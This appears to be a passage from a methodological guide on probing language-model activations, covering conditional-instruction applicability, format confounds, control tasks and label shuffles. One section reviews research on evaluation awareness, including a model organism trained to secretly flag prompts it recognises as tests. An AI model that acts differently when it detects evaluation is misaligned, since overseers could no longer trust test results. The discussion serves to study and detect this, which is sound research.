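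Activations are more promising for predicting what the model is about to do than for predicting a property of the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that on Qwen3-1.7B, activations improved predictions of a correct answer by at most about 3 points over the strongest baseline, which was within the variation between test splits. Activations led by 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B when the task was to tell refusals from wrong answers. Adherence is also a model behaviour, so activations could plausibly have a clear lead in predicting it.

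But when the study converted the Qwen refusal probe's direction into scores for possible next tokens, the ten highest were all forms of the word "as". Nearly all of the model's refusals began with "As of my knowledge cutoff". The probe clearly outperformed four text-only baselines, but it largely detected the first word the model was about to write. Under the refund rule, the equivalent probe would detect the opening brace the model was about to write.

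## Separating whether an instruction applies from the format it asks for

Under the refund rule, a probe that detects an upcoming brace looks just like a probe for applicability. Suppose a model writes JSON in 90 percent of the conversations where the rule applies and in none of the others. The response format then predicts applicability with an AUROC of 0.95, by the formula for a yes-or-no confound. The problem is worst at the last prompt token, because the model computes the first token of its response from the final activation there. After a multiple-choice question, that token is often an answer letter.

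Making every response start with the same word would not remove the cue. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) trains probes on prompt activations to predict attributes of the whole response, such as its length. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) found that activations before the response begins predict behaviour that the next token doesn't reveal, including failures to follow a format. A model about to write "Here is the answer" and then a JSON object may therefore already encode the JSON, so researchers have to separate format from applicability in the data.

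### A format confound in probes for evaluation awareness

The clearest test of a format confound comes from research on a different property, evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually train probes for it on benchmark questions and chat messages, which differ in layout as well as purpose. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Viliana Devbunova varied layout and purpose independently, using four sets of prompts:

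| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark layout** | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard benchmarks | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| **Casual layout** | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue | Users' first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

DeepSeek-V3, a language model, rewrote each suitable message as a multiple-choice question or a structured word problem while keeping what the user wanted. The median length was 248 characters for the benchmark questions and 113 for the chat messages, so Devbunova sampled chat messages to match the benchmark questions across 30 length bins. This left 1,076 of each.

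All the probes used the last prompt token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One learned from the usual contrast, benchmark questions against ordinary chat messages. The other learned from all four sets, so that layout no longer predicted the label. These are the percentages of prompts that each probe classified as "evaluation" at layer 24:

| Prompts | Correct answer | Usual training | Crossed training |
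|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual lines | evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat messages | deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten chat messages | deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe misclassified almost every example in the two sets it had not trained on. It classified none of the MuTual lines as "evaluation" but 94.5 percent of the rewritten chat messages, so its AUROC for telling those two sets apart is at most about 0.055. The result was nearly the same at every layer studied. Rewriting chat messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, which suggests that the probe responded to structure rather than formality.

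The probe may have responded to the answer the model was about to give as well as to the layout. Some of the first rewrites included an answer by mistake, for example in a field marked "Answer:". The usual probe classified only 55 to 70 percent of these multiple-choice rewrites as "evaluation", compared with 94 to 95 percent after Devbunova removed the answers. A model may be less likely to prepare an answer letter at the last token if the prompt already contains the answer. But a question with its answer filled in also looks less like a benchmark question, and the study didn't test the two explanations separately.

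The crossed training worked well, but the results are weaker evidence that the model represents evaluation. The study used only one model, and some of its data are rough proxies. For example, the first line of a MuTual dialogue may contain nothing to indicate a test. A probe could have learned to tell MuTual from ShareGPT, and human-written benchmark questions from DeepSeek's rewrites, without any concept of evaluation. The test prompts were also a random fifth of the same four sets, so every combination of purpose and layout in them had already appeared in training. A stricter test would hold out a third layout, with prompts of both purposes.

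Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used a cleaner contrast for training, deriving a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". In all six models they studied, the direction had an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. However, the test compared real chat messages with questions from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, so the source of the prompts could still have contributed to the score.

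The model may also use format as evidence. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to add a section sign to its response whenever it recognised an evaluation. Without a system prompt, the sign appeared on 90.8 percent of MMLU questions, 0.7 percent of IFEval prompts and none of the harmful requests in HarmBench. All three are benchmarks, so labelling prompts by source would often misstate what this model had recognised. Researchers studying applicability have an easier task, because the rule and the user's message determine the correct label however the model interprets them.

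### What existing work on conditional instructions offers

No published study appears to have trained a probe to detect whether an operator's conditional instruction applies. The closest is the patching work by Thavarasa and Sukumar, which used rules about numbers and letters. They listed "If the user mentions a refund, route to billing; else to support" as a realistic example but did not test it.

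*AGENTIF* tests models on realistic conditional instructions. GPT-4o satisfied only 35 percent of them, compared with 58 percent of the plainly stated instructions, and the other 14 models also did worse on the conditional ones. These models are now old, so the percentages are out of date. For probing, the larger problem is that the benchmark doesn't score an instruction whose condition isn't met, so a model that answered every question in JSON would lose no points on the refund rule.

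Some of the benchmark's conditions also depend on the response, such as a rule that applies only if the output exceeds 100 words. Activations at the end of the prompt can at most contain a prediction of whether such a condition will be met. A data set for probing at that position should use only conditions that can be checked from the user's message.

Each record in *IBBench-Light* (2026) contains a stored reference and a directive, such as a short procedure. The user asks the model either to carry out the directive or to report the reference, while the record stays the same. A Qwen model correctly carried out the directive for 132 records and correctly reported the reference for 109, but it did both for only 97. For the other 35 records where it carried out the directive correctly, it gave a wrong answer when the user wanted only the reference. The benchmark measures responses and doesn't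 include operator instructions, but keeping the text fixed while changing whether the directive applies is also the right design for a probe.

### Crossing two rules with two topics

If the refund rule is the only rule in a data set, "the rule applies" and "the user is asking about a refund" are the same label. A probe for the topic would then have a perfect score without relating the question to the rule. Adding a second rule about deliveries, and giving each prompt only one of the two rules, separates the labels:

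| | Refund question | Delivery question |
|---|---|---|
| **Refund rule** | applies | does not apply |
| **Delivery rule** | does not apply | applies |

When the four cells have equal numbers of examples, each rule applies in half of its examples and each topic falls under the rule in half of its examples, so neither rule nor topic alone predicts the label.

A linear classifier that has the rule and the topic only as separate features can't predict it either. Such a classifier adds a points for the refund rule and b points for a refund question:

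| | Refund question | Delivery question |
|---|---|---|
| **Refund rule** | a + b | a |
| **Delivery rule** | b | 0 |

The rule applies in the cells with scores a + b and 0, and does not apply in the cells with scores a and b. The four comparisons between these groups cancel in pairs. If b is positive, a + b is higher than a, but 0 is lower than b. If b is negative, both orderings reverse. Likewise, if a is positive, a + b is higher than b, but 0 is lower than a, and both orderings reverse if a is negative. If a or b is zero, the corresponding comparisons are ties. The AUROC is therefore 0.5 for every choice of a and b.

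Accuracy would be misleading here. With a = 3 and b = 1, the four scores are 4, 3, 1 and 0. A cut-off of 3.5 classifies three of the four cells correctly, so the same useless classifier has an accuracy of 75 percent.

The cancellation is exact when every prompt in a cell has the same score. In real data, pooled AUROC can differ from 0.5, for example if refund questions vary more in score than delivery questions. A paired score avoids this by putting each message under both rules and counting how often the probe gives the higher score to the prompt where the rule applies. A classifier that adds separate points for rule and message always gives the higher score to the same rule, so it is right about every refund question and wrong about every delivery question, or the reverse. With equal numbers of each, it is right in exactly half of the pairs.

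A linear probe that beats this baseline must be using information the model has already computed from the rule and the topic together. The same is not true of a probe that can multiply two readings, because it can do the matching itself. If refund is coded as +1 and delivery as −1 for both rule and topic, their product is +1 exactly when the rule applies. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* compared linear and multiplying probes in Pythia models, on a task that depends on whether tokens agree. The multiplying probes scored 16.8 to 20.0 points higher in AUROC. Researchers who want to show that the model did the matching should therefore rely on linear probes.

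Even a linear probe's success would not show that the model checks the rule's condition. The label in the crossed table is an exclusive-or, a value that depends on whether two yes-or-no features match. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of small artificial networks, notes that directions for the exclusive-or of two features are common in models. The match between rule and topic could therefore be readable as a side effect of other processing, without the model using it to decide anything. A successful probe would show that the activations contain the match, which is still more than a topic or rule detector could show.

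In the same study's toy network, the largest weight needed to read a single feature was 4, while the largest for the exclusive-or was 13.3. Standard training penalises large weights, so it favours single features and may miss the match even when it is present. A researcher should therefore try several penalty strengths on validation data before concluding that the match is absent.

### Adding decoys and reversed actions

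Even with two rules and two topics, a probe can still match words that the rule and the message share. The data set therefore also needs paraphrases, in which the rule applies but its trigger word is missing, and decoys, which repeat the trigger word although the rule does not apply.

The design also needs two versions of each rule, one that asks for JSON if the condition holds and prose otherwise, and one that swaps the formats. The swapped refund rule is "If the customer is asking about a refund, answer in prose. Otherwise, answer in JSON." Here "applies" means only that the rule's condition holds, since the operator has specified a format either way.

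Two rules, two topics, two trigger words and two versions of the action make 16 cells. Each cell below combines the operator's rule at the top of its column with the customer's message at the start of its row:

| Customer's message | Refund rule: JSON, otherwise prose | Refund rule: prose, otherwise JSON | Delivery rule: JSON, otherwise prose | Delivery rule: prose, otherwise JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
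| "The lamp came today. Can I get a refund?" | applies, JSON | applies, prose | does not apply, prose | does not apply, JSON |
| "The delivery came today. Can I get my money back?" | applies, JSON | applies, prose | does not apply, prose (decoy) | does not apply, JSON (decoy) |
| "I got my money back. When is the next delivery?" | does not apply, prose | does not apply, JSON | applies, JSON | applies, prose |
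| "I got my refund. When will the new lamp come?" | does not apply, prose (decoy) | does not apply, JSON (decoy) | applies, JSON | applies, prose |

Every message mentions both a refund and a delivery, one as news and the other as a question, and contains exactly one of the two trigger words. The rule applies in eight of the 16 cells. Both where it applies and where it doesn't, half the cells require JSON and half have a message that repeats the rule's trigger word. The required format and the repeated word therefore each predict whether the rule applies with an AUROC of 0.5. Since all four messages appear under every rule, differences between them in length or difficulty don't predict the label either.

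Whether a message works as a decoy depends on the exact wording of the condition. Thavarasa and Sukumar list a rule that begins "If the user mentions a refund", and a customer who writes "I got my refund" meets that condition, so the message can't serve as a decoy. To check the labels, a researcher can use the judge from *Beyond Similarity*, which is given the condition but not the action. That judge is instructed to answer "no" when a case is ambiguous. This makes sense for retrieving rules, but in a probing study it would label doubtful cases as negatives, so it is better to discard them.

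There is good reason to expect the condition and the answer to be separate inside a model, at least for simple rules. Thavarasa and Sukumar used reversed actions to find out which of the two an activation carries. In the run they altered, the number was above 5, so under their dog-or-cat rule the model answered "dog". They then copied in last-token activations from runs where the rule had its two outputs swapped. In Gemma-3-4B, the answer changed to "cat" at these rates:

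| Run supplying the activation | Its condition | Its answer | Changed at layers 20 to 22 | Changed at layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped rule, number above 5 | true | cat | 0% | 99% |
| Swapped rule, number 5 or below | false | dog | 97–100% | 0% |

If the copied activation carries the condition, copying "true" should leave the original answer unchanged and copying "false" should change it. This happened up to layer 22, but at layer 23 the model instead produced the word the other run had been about to output. A probe could therefore detect applicability at one layer and the upcoming answer at the next. The prompts in this study contained eight worked examples and had very short answers, so the change between layers may be less abrupt for a customer-service rule with no examples.

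Reversed actions also allow a format test like the one that the usual evaluation-awareness probe failed. A researcher trains the probe only on rules that ask for JSON when they apply, and tests it only on the reversed rules. Suppose the model writes JSON in 80 percent of the cases that require it and in no others. A probe that detects upcoming JSON will have an AUROC of 0.9 on the original rules and 0.1 on the reversed ones, while a probe that detects whether a rule applies should score about the same on both. For repeated words, the researcher trains the probe on messages where the trigger word matches the topic of the question and tests it on messages where it doesn't.

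As with the probes for malicious requests, a failure on either test shows which information the probe used, but it doesn't show that the activations lack the information the probe was meant to find. The researcher should therefore also train a probe on all 16 cells and report both results. If only that probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but a probe trained on ordinary data will not isolate it.

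The table balances the format the rule requires, not the format the model writes. Suppose a model obeys 90 percent of the time when JSON is the main action but only 60 percent of the time when JSON comes after "otherwise". It then writes JSON in 45 percent of cases where the rule applies and 30 percent of the rest, so the format it writes predicts applicability with an AUROC of 0.575. This baseline AUROC is easy to calculate from the responses, and a probe trained on all the cells should clearly beat it.

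### Counts, balance and the split

A scenario is one customer's situation, such as the order for a lamp, written as the four messages and combined with the four rules. With 100 scenarios, each of the 16 cells has 100 prompts, and the rule applies in half of the 1,600 total. When comparing two cells, such as the decoys and the paraphrases, the AUROC of a random score would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so moderate differences between cells would be visible.

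Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) give a good example of how to balance such prompts in *Position, Role or Label?*, which tests which instruction a model follows when sources such as the operator, the user and a tool's output disagree. They had AI agents write 1,080 scenarios, reviewed them, and kept the text of each instruction fixed while changing how it reached the model. In their main experiment, every source carried every option equally often. They also gave the model each option alone as a control, and checked their main findings on held-out scenarios.

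When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95 percent of the responses that followed either. The conditional rules here don't contain conflicting instructions, but they name two formats, and a model may be more likely to use the first. In the wording above, the first format is always the one for cases where the rule applies. Half of the scenarios should therefore put that format second, as in "Answer in prose, unless the customer is asking about a refund. In that case, answer in JSON."

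The control Laddha and colleagues used is just as easy to adopt. The researcher gives the model each customer message twice, once with the plain instruction "Answer in JSON" and once with "Answer in prose". A model that can't produce valid JSON for these messages will fail in the crossed data for reasons unrelated to the condition.

As with the variants in IFEval++, all 16 prompts from a scenario must stay on the same side of the split, because two prompts that differ only in their reversed actions have the same applicability label. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of how models judge hazards on construction sites, took this precaution when it divided 355 pairs of matched images into five groups, keeping both images of a pair in the same group.

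Shared phrases need the same treatment. If "money back" appears in every scenario, the probe may learn only what that phrase means under each rule. One solution is to write 20 sets of phrases, with alternatives such as "reimburse me" or "return my payment", and use each set in five scenarios. The 80 prompts that share a set stay together when the sets are divided into five groups of four. Every prompt then serves as a test case once, and each group has 20 prompts per cell. Uncertainty estimates should resample whole sets of phrases, because 1,600 related prompts provide less information than 1,600 independent ones.

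### Keeping the cases where the model ignores the rule

The applicability labels don't depend on the model's responses, but a study should still collect a response to every prompt and record its format. The prompts where the model ignored an applicable rule are some of the most valuable in this data set, so the study should keep them, although some researchers might discard them because the model "got them wrong".

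If a model obeyed every rule, the version of the rule and the format of the response would together determine applicability. Under a rule that asks for JSON when it applies, for example, every JSON response would mean that the rule applied and every prose response that it didn't. Comparing prompts with the same version and the same response format would be impossible. Disobedience breaks this link:

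| Rule: JSON if it applies, otherwise prose | Model writes JSON | Model writes prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule applies** | followed | ignored |
| **Rule does not apply** | misapplied | followed |

Both cells on the right contain prose written under the same kind of rule, but the rule applies only in the top cell. A probe that detects only the coming format should score about 0.5 between them, while a probe for applicability should give higher scores to the top cell, where the model ignored the rule. An adherence label ranks the cells in the opposite order, because the model obeyed only in the bottom one.

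A prose reply doesn't necessarily show adherence, because a model that ignored the operator and always wrote prose would still satisfy the rule in eight of the 16 cells. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, addresses this problem with a score that counts only rules that go against what the agent does without instructions. For the customer-service rules, the researcher can run each message with no rule to confirm that the model defaults to prose, then measure adherence only in the eight cells that require JSON.

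The model may ignore the rule in only a few cases. If it ignores the rule in 10 percent of the 400 prompts where the rule applies and asks for JSON, there are 40 cases to compare with up to 400 prose responses where the rule did not apply. With samples of that size, a random score's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so an AUROC of 0.65 would be good evidence but 0.55 would not. A stronger model may ignore the rule too rarely for any comparison. Placing the rule in a long system prompt, with the same additional instructions in every cell, should produce more failures. The prompts in *AGENTIF* average 1,723 words and about 12 instructions, and the models it tested satisfied only 24 to 42 percent of the conditional instructions.

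The ignored cases may also come mostly from paraphrases that the model failed to understand. Researchers should therefore make the comparison within each type of message where there are enough cases, because otherwise the probe might score well by detecting the type.

A low score on the ignored cases could mean that the probe is reading the coming format, or that it is correctly reading the model's mistaken judgement that the rule did not apply. *AGENTIF* offers a way to tell these apart. It took the conditional instructions that four models had failed, removed the condition, and ran them again. When the model now succeeded, the paper attributed the original failure to a mistake about the condition. Such mistakes made up more than 30 percent of the failures. The attribution isn't certain, because removing the condition also makes an instruction shorter and more direct.

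For the refund rule, the researcher would replace the conditional wording with "Answer in JSON" in each case where the model ignored the rule. If the model then writes JSON, it probably misjudged the condition, and a low probe score on the original prompt is weak evidence that the probe is faulty. If the model still writes prose, the format was probably the obstacle, and a probe for applicability should give the original prompt a high score.

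## Choosing control tasks and label shuffles

A crossed design balances only the features that the researcher thought to include, and many studies don't use one. Control tasks, which train the same probe on artificial labels, can help in both cases. The result depends heavily on how the researcher makes those labels, and the simplest method, shuffling all the labels, is a very weak test of an adherence probe.

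### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the method in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. The real task has 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word. If "run" is assigned the adjective tag, it is labeled an adjective in every sentence. They drew the tags in proportion to how often the real ones occur.

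Grammar is no help in predicting a random tag. The probe has to recognise the word and remember its tag, so it can only guess at words that were missing from the training data. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
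| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The hidden layer of 1,000 units adds 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 on random ones, so the extra capacity mainly helps the probe memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer reliably raised selectivity, but dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off inputs during training, did not.

High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe has merely memorised which words go with which tags, but the probe may still be reading a real feature that correlates with the label. For example, word endings help to predict parts of speech but are little help in predicting random tags, so a probe that reads only endings would look highly selective. An adherence probe that reads only the instruction type can look selective for the same reason.

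### What a control score measures

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a lookup table with no learned weights can solve the control task by returning a word's tag from training, or the most common tag if the word is new. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore penalises memorisation, although memorisation is part of knowing a language. The paper recommends using the most accurate probe available and comparing the information in an activation with the information in a simplified version, such as a fixed vector for the word that ignores its context. For adherence, the equivalent comparison is between the probe and a classifier given only the instruction type.

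A different objection comes from Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*. Their method has no separate classifier. It trains a series of vectors to place before the text, and the language model GPT-2 then predicts the tag as its next token. They compared this with two ordinary probes, on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights:

| Method | Real tags, trained model | Random tags, trained model | Random tags, random weights |
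|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 7.7% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 35.8% |

With random weights, prompting barely beat a classifier that always guesses the most common tag, on both real and random tags, so the method can learn little by itself. Its 74.5 percent accuracy on random tags with the trained model must therefore depend on what GPT-2 learned in training, presumably a good representation of which word is which. Prompting's selectivity on the trained model is the lowest, at 19.8 points, but this does not show that the method memorises the most.

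This contradicts the claim in Hewitt and Liang's abstract that only the probe can learn a control task. Their comparison of ELMo's layers also counts against the claim. The second layer scored 0.6 points lower than the first on real tags, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher. They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. A control score therefore depends on both the probe and the activations.

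Later work has kept control tasks and added other comparisons. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes that probes can decode a lot even from random features, and Barez and colleagues advise researchers to train probes on random representations as well as on control tasks. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model was trained on benchmark questions, requires both a random-label task and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions it compares. Adherence studies need both, because random labels test whether the probe is memorising, and only the surface classifier can expose a confound in the text.

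### Why a full shuffle flatters the probe

Hewitt and Liang's control was demanding because the same words appeared in the training and test data, so a probe could score well by memorizing each word's label. In an adherence study, each prompt usually appears only once. If a researcher shuffles all the labels, memorizing them doesn't help on new prompts, and the probe scores about 0.5 there however large it is. Barez and colleagues define a control task as random labels assigned to inputs, which covers both versions but doesn't distinguish between them.

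*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) illustrates why a full label shuffle does not rule out confounds. Its probes sorted the evidence given to a model into three states, with accuracies of 0.69 to 0.91 across 13 models. When the researchers shuffled the labels, average accuracy fell to 0.332, almost exactly chance. They conclude that the probes depend on meaningful labels and do not just separate arbitrary classes. But if the three states differed in prompt length, the accuracy of a probe that used only length would also fall to chance after the shuffle.

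For LLaMA-2-7B on IFEval-simple, a classifier that knows only the instruction type has an AUROC of 0.81, calculated earlier from the success rates. A full shuffle lowers this to 0.5, so the classifier has a selectivity of 0.31 even though it cannot tell successes from failures within any type. The published probe, with an AUROC of 0.77, would have a selectivity of 0.27. A full shuffle is still worth running to check the procedure, because a control score well above 0.5 suggests that test information has leaked into training.

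Some studies, such as *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), shuffle only the training labels and test on the real ones. The average score across shuffles should again be 0.5, but on adherence data single shuffles could vary widely, so one shuffle is almost worthless as a control. A probe trained on shuffled labels may rank the five instruction types in a chance order. It can score 0.81 if that order matches the real success rates and 0.19 if it is reversed.

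The same study has two more controls. One randomly compresses each activation to 64 numbers and measures how much information survives. The other is a text-only baseline that uses short character sequences. It is the only one of the three controls that could reveal a confound in the wording.

### Shuffling within each instruction type

A better control for adherence shuffles the labels within each instruction type, such as forbidden words or closing phrases, separately in the training and test data. Each type keeps its success rate, but the prompts labeled as successes are now random. A probe can predict these labels only through the instruction type.

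| What the probe reads | Real labels | Selectivity, full shuffle | Score on within-type shuffle | Selectivity, within-type shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type only | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Type, plus adherence at 0.70 within each type | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.05 |

The second row is for a probe that optimally combines type with evidence about adherence, assuming that this evidence is normally distributed within each type. Both probes have high selectivity under the full shuffle, but the probe that uses only type has zero selectivity under the within-type shuffle.

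Heo and colleagues report no such control for their probe, which scored 0.77. A control probe would also have to learn the types, and if it scored 0.77 too, the published probe's selectivity would be zero.

Statisticians use the term "restricted permutation" for shuffling labels within each level of a confound. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (2018) applies this method to machine learning in general. The shuffling breaks the direct link between features and labels but keeps the link through the confound. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) uses the average score over many such shuffles to measure how much of the confound an algorithm has learned.

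*Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) proves that this average is biased because it includes part of the real association as well as the confound's contribution. *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019) explains that this happens because a within-group shuffle returns many cases to their true label when the confound and the label are closely linked. In LLaMA-2-7B's data, about 68 percent of responses would keep their real label after a within-type shuffle, compared with 51 percent after a full one.

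Suppose the activations encoded adherence perfectly and contained no other information about instruction type. A probe would then score 1.0 on the real labels and still reach 0.68 on the shuffled ones, because the types with more successes also keep more success labels after the shuffle. A control score above 0.5 does not prove that the probe uses type. The probe's selectivity of 0.32 would still correctly show that it detects something beyond type.

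Calculating AUROC within each instruction type removes the bias. Among responses to the same type, the shuffled labels are unrelated to the real ones, so the control's AUROC averages 0.5. The shuffles then mainly show how far from 0.5 a probe with no real information would score.

### Two position controls in a study of reasoning

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used two controls that transfer well to studies of adherence. They had models answer questions step by step, then copied the activation from one token of the reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. If that run now gave the correct answer, they labelled the activation "recovering". They trained a linear probe to predict this label on each of 25 tasks.

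Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score above chance using position alone. The "origin" control gives all activations at one position the same random label, while keeping the overall success rate. It is similar to Hewitt and Liang's design, but assigns random labels to positions instead of words. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so each position keeps its own success rate.

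| Average AUROC over 25 tasks | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity against within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control tests whether a probe can read position from the activations, and the within-position control tests how much knowing the position would help the probe. Position is a weak confound here, because the within-position control reaches only 0.55 and 0.53. Instruction type in IFEval-simple is a much stronger confound, because a control based on it could score 0.81.

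These controls deal only with position. Activations at the same position come from different questions, some of which may be easier to recover than others. The probe could have learned to recognise easy questions, even though Mehrafarin and Konstas kept each question's activations on one side of the split. Comparing recovering and failed activations from the same question would test for this.

### Controls for type, template and length

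The same two designs work for the main confounds in an adherence study:

| Confound | Origin control | Within-group shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction type | One random label for each type | Shuffle among prompts with the same type |
| Prompt template | One random label for each template | Shuffle among prompts from the same template |
| Prompt length | One random label for each length bin | Shuffle among prompts in the same bin |

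An origin control needs many groups. With only five instruction types, a researcher can approximate LLaMA-2-7B's overall success rate by labelling three types as successes and two as failures, but there are only ten ways to do that. If the activations identify the type, the control probe will score close to 1.0, and the published probe's selectivity will be about −0.23. This would show that the type is easy to decode from the activations, but not whether the adherence probe uses it. A data set with dozens of templates is more suitable, if every template appears in both the training and test data.

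Origin controls also work poorly for length. Random assignment may label the shortest prompts successes, the next bin failures and the third bin successes again. A linear probe that reads length perfectly can't reproduce that pattern, so a low control score doesn't mean that length is unreadable. Position in a chain of reasoning is also ordered, so the 0.615 in the table above may understate how well a probe could read it. A within-bin shuffle avoids the problem because it keeps the real trend across lengths.

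To control for several confounds at once, a researcher can shuffle labels within combinations of them, but the groups soon become too small. Five instruction types, four templates and four length bins make 80 groups, or about six responses each in a data set of 500. If keyword-frequency responses succeed 86 percent of the time, about two in five groups of six would contain no failures, so shuffling their labels would change nothing. It is better to use fewer, wider bins, or to predict each prompt's success from all the confounds together and shuffle among prompts with similar predictions.

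A label shuffle should keep the labels of related examples together. *Refit the Probe* (2026) probes networks that track a changing state through a sequence of symbols, and its control moves the whole list of labels from one sequence to another. On a bracket-matching task, the control probes averaged about 24 percent accuracy, the level that position alone provides, while the real probes reached 100 percent. The equivalent for IFEval++ is to swap the ten outcomes of one prompt's variants with those of another prompt of the same instruction type. Shuffling the outcomes individually would separate ones that are strongly related and make the range of control scores too narrow.

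An applicability study with the 16-cell design needs a slightly different control, because its main confounds are already balanced. For each scenario, the researcher can toss a coin to decide whether to keep or reverse all 16 labels. Format, topic and trigger word still don't predict the label within a scenario, but whether the rule applies no longer predicts it across scenarios. If several scenarios share a set of phrases, the researcher should use one coin toss for all of them.

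### Choosing the layer and position

A model with 32 layers and five candidate positions offers 160 probes to choose from, so luck can raise the best score considerably. If random scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of ten independent ones averages 0.58. Neighbouring layers are similar, so 160 probes are equivalent to far fewer independent tries, but the control still has to include the same search over layers and positions.

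Noël showed how large this effect can be for evaluation awareness. The published statistic was the largest distance between a direction's AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. Noël rebuilt the direction 200 times from the same 204 pairs of prompts, each time choosing at random which prompt in each pair counted as positive. For Qwen2.5-7B, the random directions averaged a distance of 0.220 with one prompt format and 0.203 with another, compared with the published value of 0.190. An AUROC of 0.69 was therefore no better than random labels could produce, partly because the test classes differed so much in wording that many directions separated them.

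The best layer also moved when Noël resampled the test items, across a median of 26 percent of the model's layers and a maximum of 83 percent. A claim that adherence is encoded at layer 14 should therefore come with the range of layers that score best across repeated samples.

Choosing the layer, position and weight penalty without the data used for the final score avoids this problem. With five folds, the researcher makes these choices on four, scores the probe on the fifth, and repeats until every fold has been scored. Mehrafarin and Konstas chose among eight penalties this way. For both models, the layer they report was within 0.003 of the best of three, so the choice of layer hardly mattered. They gave each control probe the penalty chosen for the real probe, which saves computation but may put the control at a disadvantage. Repeating the whole selection for every shuffle is safer.

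The score used to choose the layer also matters. Heo and colleagues found that Phi-3-mini's pooled AUROC at the last prompt token fell from 0.88 at the early layer to 0.65 at the last, and they suggest that instruction-following is more prominent early in the model. The drop could instead occur because instruction type is easier to decode from the early layer, just as word identity may have been easier to decode from ELMo's first layer. Choosing the layer by within-type AUROC avoids favouring the one that best reveals instruction type.

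### Repeated shuffles and small selectivities

One shuffle gives one random score, so a study should run many and report their mean and spread. If b of m shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

With ten label shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 0.09, even if the real score beats every shuffled score, while with 200 it can fall to 0.005. The range of shuffled scores describes a probe with no real information. To estimate the uncertainty of the real score, the researcher also needs to resample the tasks.

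A positive selectivity can come entirely from noise in the control. Mehrafarin and Konstas report positive within-position selectivity for all 50 of their main probes. One of these, Qwen 2.5 7B's probe for Causal Judgement (a set of questions about what caused an event), had a selectivity of 0.042. Its AUROC was only 0.524, with a standard deviation of 0.053 between folds. The selectivity reached 0.042 only because the control scored 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

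Unequal label frequencies can have the same effect when a study uses accuracy. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probes models that process images and text for the answers to 191 multiple-choice questions, and draws its control answers evenly from A, B, C and D. But A is the real answer to 71 of the questions. A probe that always chose A would be right 37 percent of the time on the real task and about 25 percent on the control, so its selectivity would be 12 points even though it used no information about the questions. At one position, selectivity was under 10 percent, and the paper reasonably concludes that the position holds no answer-specific information. At the other position, where selectivity exceeded 25 percent, up to 12 points could come from the label frequencies. Shuffling the real answers instead of drawing new ones would have kept those frequencies the same in both tasks.

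*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) includes a control that exposed this kind of shortcut. Its probes predicted an object's colour, and were scored as correct if the right answer was among their top ten predictions. In six models, the probes were at least 82 percent accurate. The control probes did as well or better in all six, because the data contained only about eight colours and learning that list was enough. By contrast, when the probes predicted an object's category, selectivity reached 0.77 in one model.

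A small selectivity can also hide a substantial result. In the LLaMA-2-7B example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.70 within every instruction type had a pooled selectivity of only 0.05, because the pooled score depends little on ranking within types. A study that finds 0.05 should report the within-type AUROC before calling the effect negligible.

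## Testing on instruction types the probe has not seen

Control tasks and within-type scores still test a probe on instruction types it was trained on. To claim that a model represents adherence in general, researchers must test the probe on new types. They can also hold out tasks, wordings or templates, and each choice exposes a different confound.

### What each held-out test exposes

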